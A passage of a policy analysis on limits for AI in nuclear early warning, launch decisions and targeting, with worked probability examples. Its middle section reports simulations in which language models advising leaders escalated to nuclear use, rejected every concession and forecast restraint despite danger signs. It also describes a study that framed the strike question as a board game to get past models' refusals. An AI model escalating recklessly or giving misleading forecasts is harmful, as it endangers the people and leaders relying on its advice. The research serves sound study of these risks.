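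Perimeter is the only case in which a ban might have prohibited something a state built, and it is not clear that the ban would have helped. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait. Removing that option might have increased the pressure to act on the warning itself.

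### Whether a ban would achieve anything

Supporters can argue that states would give up little by accepting a ban that only codified existing practice. In the United States, a warning already passes through several people before the president hears of it. The ban would matter if a command later wanted to remove the human assessor to save two minutes. Su and colleagues make a similar case for banning autonomous nuclear weapons, which they believe no state yet operates. They argue for acting early because technology often develops faster than the rules for it. A state also gives up a capability more easily before it has paid for it.

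The assessor rule would also set a clear standard. Investigators would only have to determine who made the assessment, not whether a person's involvement was "meaningful". If no person made it, that would prove a violation.

The rule's main weakness is that its question is simple enough to answer with a signature. In 2003 the US Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft while people were nominally in control. Scharre argued in the CSIS debate that the operators did not understand the automation well enough to control it. A European Leadership Network scenario set in 2029 puts a nuclear operator in a similar position. A deep-learning model that has correctly detected every test launch reports a barrage of missiles launched from Chinese submarines, and the operator has little time to check. If the operator signed the assessment, it would comply with the assessor rule.

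If no state lets software assess attacks alone, the ban would also change nothing at first. This would be harmless in itself, but governments could cite the ban as proof that they had dealt with automation in warning, and pressure for a more demanding standard might fade.

An exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology ran for officials and AI researchers suggests one remedy. Some technical participants thought that using an algorithm to generate a hypothesis, which people then have to verify, was easier to defend than using it to confirm one. An assessor rule could include this distinction by allowing software output to prompt an assessment but not to be the only evidence for it. This would make the ban much more useful, but it would also turn the ban into a short version of the standard for human judgment.

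### The fear of missed attacks

Arguments for a human check usually focus on false alarms, but a state may worry more about missing a real attack and could turn to automation as a result. Su and colleagues describe a concern about failing to detect a fast, precise or stealthy strike, whether nuclear or conventional, and expect it to lead to wider use of AI.

China has particular reason for this concern. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group note that its deterrent relies on mobile launchers, which are safe only while the United States does not know where they all are. If AI made it easier to find them, China might lose much of its force in a first strike that it noticed too late.

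The growth of China's warning network fits this fear. The network includes satellites, radars that look for stealth aircraft and radars that look for low-flying cruise missiles. Such targets produce weak signals, which a learned model may detect better than a fixed threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology also quotes the China specialist Fiona Cunningham, who thinks the Chinese military may be more open to some emerging technologies to compensate for its shortcomings. Yang Chengjun, a retired officer of China's missile force, has claimed that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. Still, Su and colleagues find no direct link yet between AI and China's warning network, so the move towards automation remains a prediction.

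The earlier illustration shows how this fear changes the value of a human check. The officer rejects nine out of ten false alarms, but also one in 20 warnings of real attacks. Over a billion days with a one-in-a-million chance of attack each day, the officer stops about 9,000 false alarms and wrongly rejects warnings of about 50 real attacks, or one for every 180 false alarms stopped.

If leaders believe that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000, the officer still stops about 9,000 false alarms but now rejects about 50,000 real attacks, more than five for every false alarm stopped. A government that expects a surprise attack, as it is most likely to in a crisis, may therefore see the officer as a danger. The calculation leaves out how much harm each error would do, which again depends on whether the state's forces could survive an attack.

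The assessor rule need not make this problem worse. It would allow China to use a learned model to search for faint signals and alert an officer when it finds one, which should reduce missed attacks. The learned-model ban would prohibit that model, so China would have the most reason to refuse the ban.

### What Congress has considered

US bills have also focused on launch. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of both chambers introduced in 2023, would have barred using federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), it would ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons or spy on Americans, and from firing autonomous weapons to kill without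 human authorization.

The defense act for fiscal year 2026 took a different approach. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to write policy on advanced AI and to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The Institute for Law & AI lists these requirements among the act's most notable on AI. The framework might cover models in the warning system, but only to assess them, not to restrict what they do.

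On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the 2027 act that includes limits on military AI. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill essentially bans the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". If that phrase applies to nuclear launches as well as lethal force, the bill would allow AI a role in a launch as long as some human judgment remained. Chaudhry and Klein had already criticized "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because it could permit very little human judgment.

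Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, adds that the same framework urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. ARI's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* reports that the House draft did not adopt stronger requirements for human control over autonomous weapons. The limits in the committee's text could therefore change before a final act.

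All these bills, as their sponsors and the press describe them, would still allow software to assess an attack alone, provided that a person ordered the launch. Congress could extend the 2023 bill's approach by barring money for any system that issues an attack assessment without a named human assessor.

### How the versions do on the four tests

The assessor rule has the clearest wording, provided it defines an attack assessment by its content, so that nobody can avoid the rule by calling an assessment an "alert". But an officer who only reads out the software's label would clearly comply with it. The alert rule needs a list of forbidden changes, because states organize readiness differently and Perimeter can transfer authority without changing an alert level. The terms "machine-only" and "learned" are both open to dispute.

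The United States could follow the rules on assessors, heads of state and alert levels, since it already staffs its warning centers around the clock. Even Pakistan, with well under a minute to judge some Indian missiles, could have an officer approve each assessment, though the officer could do little more than press a button. The learned-model ban might require a state to remove software it already depends on. Mineiro said that the certified US systems for warning and attack assessment all use AI, but she was using a broad definition of AI, so it is unclear from her statement how much of that software a ban would affect.

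Other governments could verify almost none of this. The Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group point out that algorithms are invisible, unlike missiles and nuclear facilities. Satellites could show launchers leaving their garrisons, but not whether a person or a program had sent them. Domestic checks would be easier. The Senate's 1980 investigation showed that legislators can find out what happened inside a warning center, and the assessor rule would identify a person for them to start with.

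The ban on learned models has almost no chance of being accepted. *AI and nuclear command control and communications P5 perspectives* (2024), which draws on confidential talks among experts from the five states, found that all five value AI for detecting threats early. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization*, quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended AI for early warning, launch detection and merging sensor data. Russia would probably accept an alert rule only if it exempted Perimeter.

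The assessor rule has better prospects. The experts in those talks also said that all five states emphasize human oversight, and the rule would not require any of them to remove software. A named assessor resembles the responsible official in Russia's submission on autonomous weapons. Russian negotiators would probably resist adding a requirement that the assessor have evidence from outside the software, though that requirement would give the rule most of its value.

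## Limits on AI that proposes or ranks responses

Suppose an adversary fires one small nuclear weapon at a US base overseas. The warning system reports it correctly and officers confirm it. A program then gives the president three responses, all nuclear and ranked by expected military effect, and the president picks the smallest. People make every decision, but nobody considers a conventional strike, an offer to talk or a day's delay. Standards for judging an attack would not help, because officers judged this one correctly.

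Presidents have always chosen from options that other people wrote, and staff draw up most of the existing US options in advance, when colleagues have time to object. Software could instead write options during a crisis, and perhaps only one or two people would look at them before the president did.

### Four kinds of tool

Some decision support tools summarize sensor data, intelligence and messages in a short text or a single display. In the example, the summary might report the explosion, the casualties and the state of US forces, but omit a message from the adversary's foreign ministry asking for talks. The president can question what the summary includes, but has no reason to ask about the omitted message.

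Other tools predict how an adversary will react. Saltini and colleagues describe software that forecasts how a situation will develop and lets commanders compare "what-if" scenarios in real time. Suppose the president would hold back if the chance of a second strike were below 50 percent. A forecast of 60 percent would then lead the president to retaliate, although nobody has data on enough nuclear crises to know whether the right figure was 30 percent. After retaliation, nobody could learn whether the adversary would otherwise have struck again, so the forecast could not be proved wrong.

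A third group of tools builds or ranks options. Saltini and colleagues report that command centers such as STRATCOM and NORAD already have software that quickly presents options and their consequences, though they do not establish that it uses learned models. The order of a ranked list depends on the criterion used. Sorting by damage to enemy forces favors large strikes, while sorting by the chance of ending the war might favor no strike. A leader who sees only the list may not know which criterion produced it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) warns that commanders under pressure could receive menus that "neglect creative, human-centered solutions".

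Adaptive targeting means updating and re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives or the battlefield changes. In the process that Saltini and colleagues describe, and partly infer, software merges satellite images, drone footage and other reports with a database of known targets. It then ranks the targets by threat, importance and location, and may suggest a different weapon. Officers review and approve the changes, and the orders go out over military networks. After a strike, sensors report the damage and the cycle begins again.

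People approve every step in this process but may lose sight of the original decision. Suppose the president orders strikes on two airfields, intending to strike nothing else. The aircraft move to a civilian airport beside a city, and the software proposes striking the airport instead. An officer might approve this as a technical update, while the adversary would see an attack on a city. The public record does not show which changes would have to go back to the president.

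### Experiments with language models

Much of the evidence on how AI might advise leaders comes from simulated crises involving language models. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models run eight invented countries. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), all five models escalated in some form, even from a neutral start and with peaceful alternatives available. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives a more cautious summary of the same study: most models escalated, and some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

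Tests of newer models have not settled the question. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

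At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. In two of the three all-out nuclear wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower step, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in the third.

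The games also tested how well the models forecast their opponents' actions. When the models underestimated an opponent, their forecasts were too low by an average of 135 to 179 points on Payne's scale, depending on the model. Threatening a strategic nuclear strike scores 850 on that scale and all-out war scores 1,000, so the average underestimate was about as large as the gap between the two. In several games a model identified signs of danger and still forecast restraint, which would have misled a leader who relied on the forecast.

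Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran a simpler but much larger test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force.

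Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers on escalation and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by about 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models and had no significant effect on the other five.

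The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes them pick somewhat randomly among likely answers. Operators could reduce this randomness, which would make the advice more repeatable but not better.

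Such variation would let a user steer the result. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 20 percent of runs on the same question, an officer who asked five times would have a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), and could pass on only that answer.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested how much the language of a question matters. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. The instructions stressed winning, did not mention civilians and made a nuclear launch certain to win. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a strike.

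In the scenario where the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, telling the model to reason in English raised the launch rate to 93 percent, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 percent. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of language. These results show how much one instruction can matter, but they are weak evidence about a real crisis, where the other side might retaliate and leaders would care about the dead.

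GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, and its results differ widely.

| Study | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One choice among five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long game against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same game with a fixed end | Every game |
| Touchent, English | One move, with certain victory and no retaliation | Every run |

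The rows measure different things, and the studies used different model settings. Still, a buyer would think GPT-5.2 very restrained after seeing only the first row and reckless after seeing only the last.

### What the simulations leave out

None of the three studies included a leader who received the advice, so they cannot show whether anyone would follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a US Military Academy group with the general public. It found the military group less prone to automation bias and concluded that training can reduce this bias. That is reassuring about bad recommendations, which a skeptical leader can reject, but less so about short lists of options, because a leader may reject every option listed without thinking of another.

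Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with the models', so a rate of 20 percent for nuclear threats could be higher or lower than that of real advisers. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

A game's incentives may also push models towards force. Payne's games nearly all ended in a knockout, and none ended in a negotiated draw. A model that conceded would have moved closer to defeat, whereas a real government might accept a small loss to avoid a nuclear war.

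A military would also adapt a model with its own instructions and documents before using it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that users can bring a model's advice into line with their aims through simple interventions, and argues that this should temper fears about such models in national security. It adds that governments sometimes need to escalate. But Touchent's experiment suggests that simple instructions can also make a model more aggressive.

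There is no public evidence that any state uses a language model to recommend nuclear responses, so the experiments are mainly relevant to whether a state should start doing so.

### The case for using such tools

The strongest argument for these tools is that existing menus of options are already narrow, and a US president may have no time to ask for an alternative to the prepared plans. Software that worked out a smaller strike or a conventional response within a minute might make restraint possible where those plans did not. Mineiro argued in the CSIS debate that AI should process data on incoming missiles so that leaders have more time to think about the consequences of a response. She also wanted it used for modeling, wargames and exercises, which could help leaders discover options long before they needed them.

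Scharre replied that leaders would cede judgment to the software even with a person in the loop, and that the software might fail in a crisis after working well in peacetime. He did not object to every use of AI, and distinguished tools involved in decisions from those used elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise, such as software for designing chips.

More options also take longer to consider. On Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes. If each option takes a minute to understand, three options leave four minutes for advice and reflection, while six leave one. With less time, leaders would depend more on the tool's ranking, which could narrow their choice in practice.

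This suggests treating planning differently from a crisis. In peacetime, staff can use software to search for options they had overlooked and spend weeks checking them, but after a warning they might have only a minute. A rule could allow software to propose only options that people had reviewed before the crisis, although this would prevent it from quickly generating new ones, which is what makes the tools attractive. The rule also wouldn't address bias in the plans. Kimball worries that AI's speed could weaken human oversight of both the plans and the decisions.

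### Three proposed limits

#### Keeping AI out of nuclear targeting

Kimball proposes that states should not use AI-assisted software to select targets in nuclear war plans, or for adaptive targeting after nuclear weapons have been used in a conflict. He presents this as one example of the "firebreaks" he wants in command systems.

The limit would keep targets from drifting from airfields to a city, or at least force people to propose each change themselves. It would also keep software from speeding up a nuclear exchange while leaders might still be able to stop it. The main objection is that outdated targets can be worse, because without quick updates a commander might strike an empty base or a place where civilians have since taken shelter. One reply is that software could still flag a target as out of date, as long as a person had to choose whether to replace it or cancel the strike.

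Deciding what counts as selection is harder. Launch planning has long relied on algorithms to calculate trajectories, and a ban on all "AI-assisted software" might seem to include them. Image-recognition software that finds a mobile missile launcher does not select a target, but an officer who receives 20 detections will probably choose from among them. A workable text could forbid software from proposing, ranking or replacing nuclear targets, while allowing it to locate objects and calculate flight paths. Even under that text, software would still influence the choice if it found some kinds of target more easily than others.

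#### Excluding language models

A state could bar language models from any tool that summarizes a nuclear crisis for leaders, predicts an adversary's response or proposes options. Much of the argument for this comes from Shanahan, who considers today's language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He is also wary of AI agents, which can act across systems without direct human intervention, and doubts anyone could ever integrate them safely into NC3. But he does not call for a general ban on language models, and his minimum demand is disclosure. Jensen and colleagues oppose using these models to make nuclear decisions but expect them to influence the analysis that leaders receive.

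The models' inconsistency is a better argument for the exclusion than their aggressiveness, because aggressiveness varies widely with the design of the test. But a conventional program that ranks options by a fixed formula could narrow a choice just as much, and would do so the same way every time. The exclusion also wouldn't cover text that analysts elsewhere in government had drafted with a language model, so the state would need Shanahan's disclosure rule too.

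#### Always showing waiting and non-use

A tool that offers a nuclear option could also be required to show what would happen if the leader waited, and which non-nuclear options the leader has, such as a conventional strike, diplomacy or no response. Waiting is a separate choice because it keeps the nuclear options open, though it may mean losing some forces. This requirement seems to have no prominent sponsor, but it follows from Kimball's warning about menus.

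Work by Jensen and colleagues offers some support for this. They reran a sample of questions and allowed the models to reject every listed answer, which the models did in 12 of 64 responses to escalation scenarios and 14 of 24 on arms control. Most of the models' alternatives combined the listed options or added conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The researchers also note that their fixed menu had no option to consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information. A menu written for a president could have the same gaps.

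Payne's models were offered eight concessions and never chose one, which shows that listing an option is not enough. A tool built on such a model might list waiting every time and always rank it last. The rule would therefore work better if it also barred the software from ranking the options, or required a person to write the case for waiting in advance. The rule should also cover how the options are presented. A display that showed the expected losses from waiting in large red figures and omitted the expected deaths from retaliation would comply with the wording while pushing the leader towards a launch.

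### How the limits fare on the four tests

| Limit | Clear wording? | Workable at home? | Can others check it? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear targeting | Only if it separates finding targets from choosing them | Hard for a state that aims at mobile forces | No | Unlikely for the United States |
| No language models in nuclear advice | Clear for the tool, less so for text that staff bring in | Yes, while no state depends on them | No | Possible if narrow |
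| Always show waiting and non-use | Clear if it sets the content and layout | Yes, with advance preparation | Barely | Most likely |

The targeting limit conflicts with stated US policy. Saltini and colleagues report that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review treats "adaptive nuclear planning" as an essential function of NC3. Washington would probably have to give up AI in this function while Russia and China secretly kept theirs, and it could not tell whether they had. A limit on replacing targets during a war, but not on peacetime planning, would be a smaller sacrifice, but commanders would most want the software during a war.

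Excluding language models from proposing or ranking responses would be easier now than later, because no state is known to rely on them for this. STRATCOM, which wants AI to speed up decisions, would probably resist a ban on all AI tools that advise leaders. The pledge by the United States, Britain and France to keep people involved in "informing" nuclear decisions may already cover such tools, but having a person read out a machine's list of options might be enough to satisfy the pledge.

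The rule on waiting would require states to add something to a screen rather than remove software. Other governments could not see the screen, but a state's own legislature could inspect it or watch an exercise. US policy already allows a president to wait, so the rule would change little in principle.

Some officials might object that publicly promising to consider waiting would weaken deterrence, since an adversary might expect no retaliation. But the rule would leave every nuclear option available, and a state could apply it without announcing it. The objection is stronger for a state that expects to lose most of its weapons in a first strike, because waiting might leave its leaders with very few options.

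## Design principles that states could declare

Other governments cannot see whether a state obeys limits on what its advice software may do. A state could instead declare how it has built its system, for example by promising that nothing connects its warning software to its launch equipment. Other governments still could not inspect the wiring, but the promise would depend less on what an officer manages to do in the three minutes before a first report, because engineers settle a design years before a crisis.

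The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Resolution 80/23, which Kimball quotes, urges nuclear-weapon states to publish national policies that do the same for command systems containing AI.

### Separating warning tools from launch systems

The Arms Control Association is developing its "firebreaks" with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. Under the plan in the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, specialists in AI and nuclear operations will draft specific policy options, test them in tabletop exercises focused on the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same policies would work there.

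Kimball wants a physical gap between AI warning tools and launch authority, which would leave no path for a signal between them. A faulty program could still display a false attack, but it could not transmit an order, and an intruder who took over the warning software could not use it to reach the launch network. A firewall gives weaker protection because it is software, which can fail or let an intruder through. Where some data must cross, engineers can install a one-way link, hardware that passes data in only one direction.

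The wording is unclear because authority is a legal power, and a computer can't be physically disconnected from one. A clearer declaration would name the networks that carry launch orders, codes and targeting data. Targeting data belong on the list because software for adaptive targeting would otherwise have a legitimate reason to connect to the weapons.

The declaration would also have to cover tools that are not labelled nuclear. Kimball warns that if nuclear and conventional command systems are merged, misconfigured software meant for conventional operations could lead to accidental nuclear use. Russia could hardly declare full separation without exempting or redesigning Perimeter, whose sensors help trigger the transfer of launch authority to a duty crew.

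A more basic weakness is that people can pass a machine's error across the gap. The false report of 2,200 missiles reached Brzezinski by telephone and would have reached Carter the same way, so physical separation would not have stopped it. An American launch already requires a president and several crews, so a mistaken one would almost certainly result from people passing on an error in this way.

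Separation at least forces a person to be involved, but the value of that depends on what the person knows. Suppose the warning software reports a false attack once a year. If an officer who can telephone the radar site catches 99 of every 100 such errors, one gets past the officer every hundred years on average. If an officer who has only the display catches half of them, one gets past every two years on average. A state's declaration of separation would be the same in both cases because the wiring is the same.

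### Two sensor channels with nothing in common

A state could declare that every attack assessment draws on at least two sensor channels that share no model or data. This principle extends dual phenomenology from the sensors to the software that processes their data. No organization seems to have proposed it in quite this form. Saltini and Pan (2024) come closest in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, where they want NC3 to follow the "defense in depth" of nuclear power plants, in which engineers layer safety systems that are very unlikely to fail at the same time.

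If an infrared channel and a radar channel each raise a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will raise one in the same hour on average once every million hours, or 114 years.

Now suppose both channels use the same model to clean up their data, and 5 percent of each channel's errors come from that model and so appear in both. If *p* is the error rate of one channel and *s* is the shared part, the rate of joint errors is:

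s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The second, for coincidences between the remaining errors, is about 0.9 in a million. Joint errors therefore occur about 51 times as often as before, or once every two years and three months.

| Share of errors common to both channels | Average time between joint false alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 114 years |
| 0.1% | 57 years |
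| 1% | 10 years |
| 5% | 2 years 3 months |
| 20% | 7 months |

Even one shared error in 1,000 doubles the rate at which both channels err together. Better sensors do not make up for shared errors. If the shared model made each channel ten times as accurate but still caused 5 percent of the remaining errors, the two would err together about once in 23 years, five times as often as the less accurate independent pair. A command that judged the model by each channel's own accuracy would see a large improvement and miss the increase in joint errors.

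Military plans could easily produce such sharing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks, based on features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi also suggests using AI to spot faulty sensors. Any of these tools could help, but if one copy served both channels, its mistakes would affect both. A fault detector that wrongly reported that two faulty sensors were working would be especially damaging, because officers would probably stop looking for a fault.

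A state could still fuse the two channels. It could keep them separate all the way to an officer's screen and have a program combine them afterwards, as a third source. The officer could then see if the fused score was high while the radar showed nothing.

The phrase "no model or data" is too narrow, though. The faulty chip in 1980 was in a communications device, and the training data in 1979 entered the live warning system. A declaration limited to models and sensor data would arguably cover neither failure. "No shared component between the sensor and the officer" would have covered both, but few states could truthfully claim this, because buildings, power supplies and clocks are components too.

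Training data are harder to keep separate than equipment. Two contractors might build models that share no code but train them on the same few recorded launches and simulated attacks. Both models could then fail on the same unfamiliar rocket. A simple hand-written program in one channel may therefore be more useful than a second learned model, even if it is less accurate.

### A ceiling on the probability of accidental launch

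Saltini and Pan think promises about design can mislead, because a state may keep them all and still run a high risk. They propose that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as 1 in 10,000,000 per year, and leave each other free to choose how to stay below it.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. At first, US regulators only prescribed safety features. After a 1975 study estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents, and even more after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, they began to regulate by risk as well. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. In the commission's example of such a rule, a regulator requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet without choosing between a rip cord and an automatic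 device. Saltini and Pan argue that this approach suits AI because the technology changes faster than anyone can write prescriptions and each state will use it differently.

To estimate the probability, analysts draw an event tree, which starts from one fault and branches at each safeguard. Saltini and Pan sketch a tree that begins with an AI system inventing threat data. With assumed numbers, it might run as follows:

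- The system invents an attack once a year.
- Backup systems fail to correct the data 1 time in 1,000.
- Operators who check the source data miss the error 1 time in 100.
- A leader who receives the false warning orders a launch 1 time in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 10 million per year, which equals the ceiling. But if the operators see only the picture that the backup systems have already approved, they might miss the error half the time, and the result would rise to 1 in 200,000, or 50 times the ceiling. As with the sensor channels, the result depends mostly on whether the safeguards fail independently.

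The level of the ceiling matters because the risk accumulates across states and years. If nine states each just met a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year for 50 years (450 state-years), the probability of at least one accidental launch would be 1 − 0.9999⁴⁵⁰, or about 4.4 percent. With a ceiling of 1 in 10 million, it would be about 1 in 22,000. Keeping the 50-year risk below 1 percent would require a ceiling of about 1 in 45,000. These figures assume that the states' risks are independent, which is optimistic because one state's response to a false alarm could set off an alarm in another.

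#### Whether anyone can estimate it

The historical record cannot show whether a state's risk of accidental launch is 1 in 1,000 per year or 1 in 10 million. The nine nuclear-armed states have had nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has launched one by accident. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 per state per year, there would still be a 61 percent chance of no accidental launches over that period. Showing by testing that a state's risk is as low as 1 in 10 million would also be very difficult.

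The event tree is reliable only if its probabilities are sound and it includes all the important branches. Reactor engineers have long operating records for pumps and valves, and some methods for newer equipment. The Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research center, has developed a framework for estimating how often digital reactor controls will fail from a common cause. Nobody has comparable records of how presidents respond to false warnings. The tree could also leave out branches. Shanahan wants risk analysis to extend beyond NC3 to conventional sensors, intelligence systems and information networks, including seemingly unrelated uses of AI. Analysts could hardly list every fault that might start there.

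The probability of an accidental launch also changes with the political situation. Suppose a state spends 1 percent of the time in severe crisis, when an accidental launch is 1,000 times as likely as usual. Its average risk is then about 11 times the peacetime figure, and about 90 percent of that risk falls within the crisis periods. Deliberate deception by an adversary also has no stable frequency that engineers could measure.

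Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. They write that risk assessment is poorly suited to human and organizational factors, and that countries may be unable to quantify the risk confidently or may find even the lowest achievable figure unacceptable. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but a weaker reason to declare the result. A government that needed to report 1 in 10 million could reach that figure by assuming slightly more attentive operators, and its public might mistake it for a measurement.

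The ceiling can also conflict with the goal from which Saltini and Pan derive it, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use. If AI cut a state's risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million, the state would meet the goal but exceed the ceiling. If AI raised the risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in 20 million, the state would stay under the ceiling but fail to meet the goal. A state could also exclude the most worrying case, a launch that a leader orders on a false warning, by classifying it as deliberate, which in one sense it is.

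The event tree is more useful for comparisons. Analysts who cannot tell whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million may still be able to show that a new tool removes a safeguard. A state could declare, without publishing a risk estimate, that it compares each new design with the old one in this way and rejects any that is worse.

### Regular fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit, is the main advocate of fail-safe reviews. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes them as periodic, comprehensive reviews of a state's nuclear weapon systems, meant to find vulnerabilities and strengthen protection against accidental or unauthorized use. A state can carry one out without negotiating with other states.

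The United States has held two fail-safe reviews. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to chair an independent committee on nuclear command and control, and the government later carried out its recommendations. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* notes that no similar review followed for three decades. Congress then ordered one in the defense act for fiscal year 2022. Its scope included the systems for tactical warning and attack assessment, and NTI said its aims included protecting against mistaken use after a false warning. The committee that conducted this second review finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. Of the four principles, review is the only one that a state has already applied explicitly to the upstream steps.

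More frequent checks exist, but the people who run the system carry out at least some of them. The U.S. Code requires the commanders of STRATCOM and Cyber Command to assess the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control every year, and it also calls for a report every two years on delivery platforms and the command system. Independent reviews have tended to happen only when something prompted them. GAO (2018), the audit office of Congress, reports that the Pentagon's internal and independent reviews of the nuclear enterprise in 2014 responded to incidents involving the nuclear forces and their senior leaders. A promise to hold an independent review every five years, whether or not anything had gone wrong, would be a real change.

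Older methods of review may not suit AI. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, or that testing can adequately validate a technology. It adds that frontier model developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review committee would need expertise in both fields. It would also need to reconvene after major software changes, because a contractor can now update warning software many times in five years.

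#### The Federation's risk-assessment framework

The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, written by a policy fellow, proposes a method that such reviews could use. STRATCOM would write the framework with the Pentagon's nuclear deterrence and policy offices, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

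The framework would examine three kinds of failure. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently produces false content, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would test whether operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure defer to the model. They would also simulate combined attacks on the model and its operators, such as corrupted training data or inputs designed to hijack the model. The second test is the most relevant to early warning because it could show whether people pass along a machine's error, which a wiring diagram or accuracy score would not show.

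The memo also proposes that DARPA and the digital office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Defense and Energy Departments approve military requirements for nuclear weapons. AI specialists would then hear about a risky design before the government had paid for it.

The Federation of American Scientists does not set a pass mark, so the government could run every test, record poor results and field the tool anyway. STRATCOM would also help write and apply the framework used to assess systems it operates. The independent review committee could address part of this by auditing a sample of the assessments. It could also check whether sensor channels share software and look for forgotten links to the launch network, so regular reviews would make the other declarations more likely to be true.

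### What an unverified declaration is worth

Skeptics fairly object that states can easily promise not to do things they never intended to do. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that Biden and Xi found it easy to agree to keep AI out of the launch decision because neither would ever have considered the alternative.

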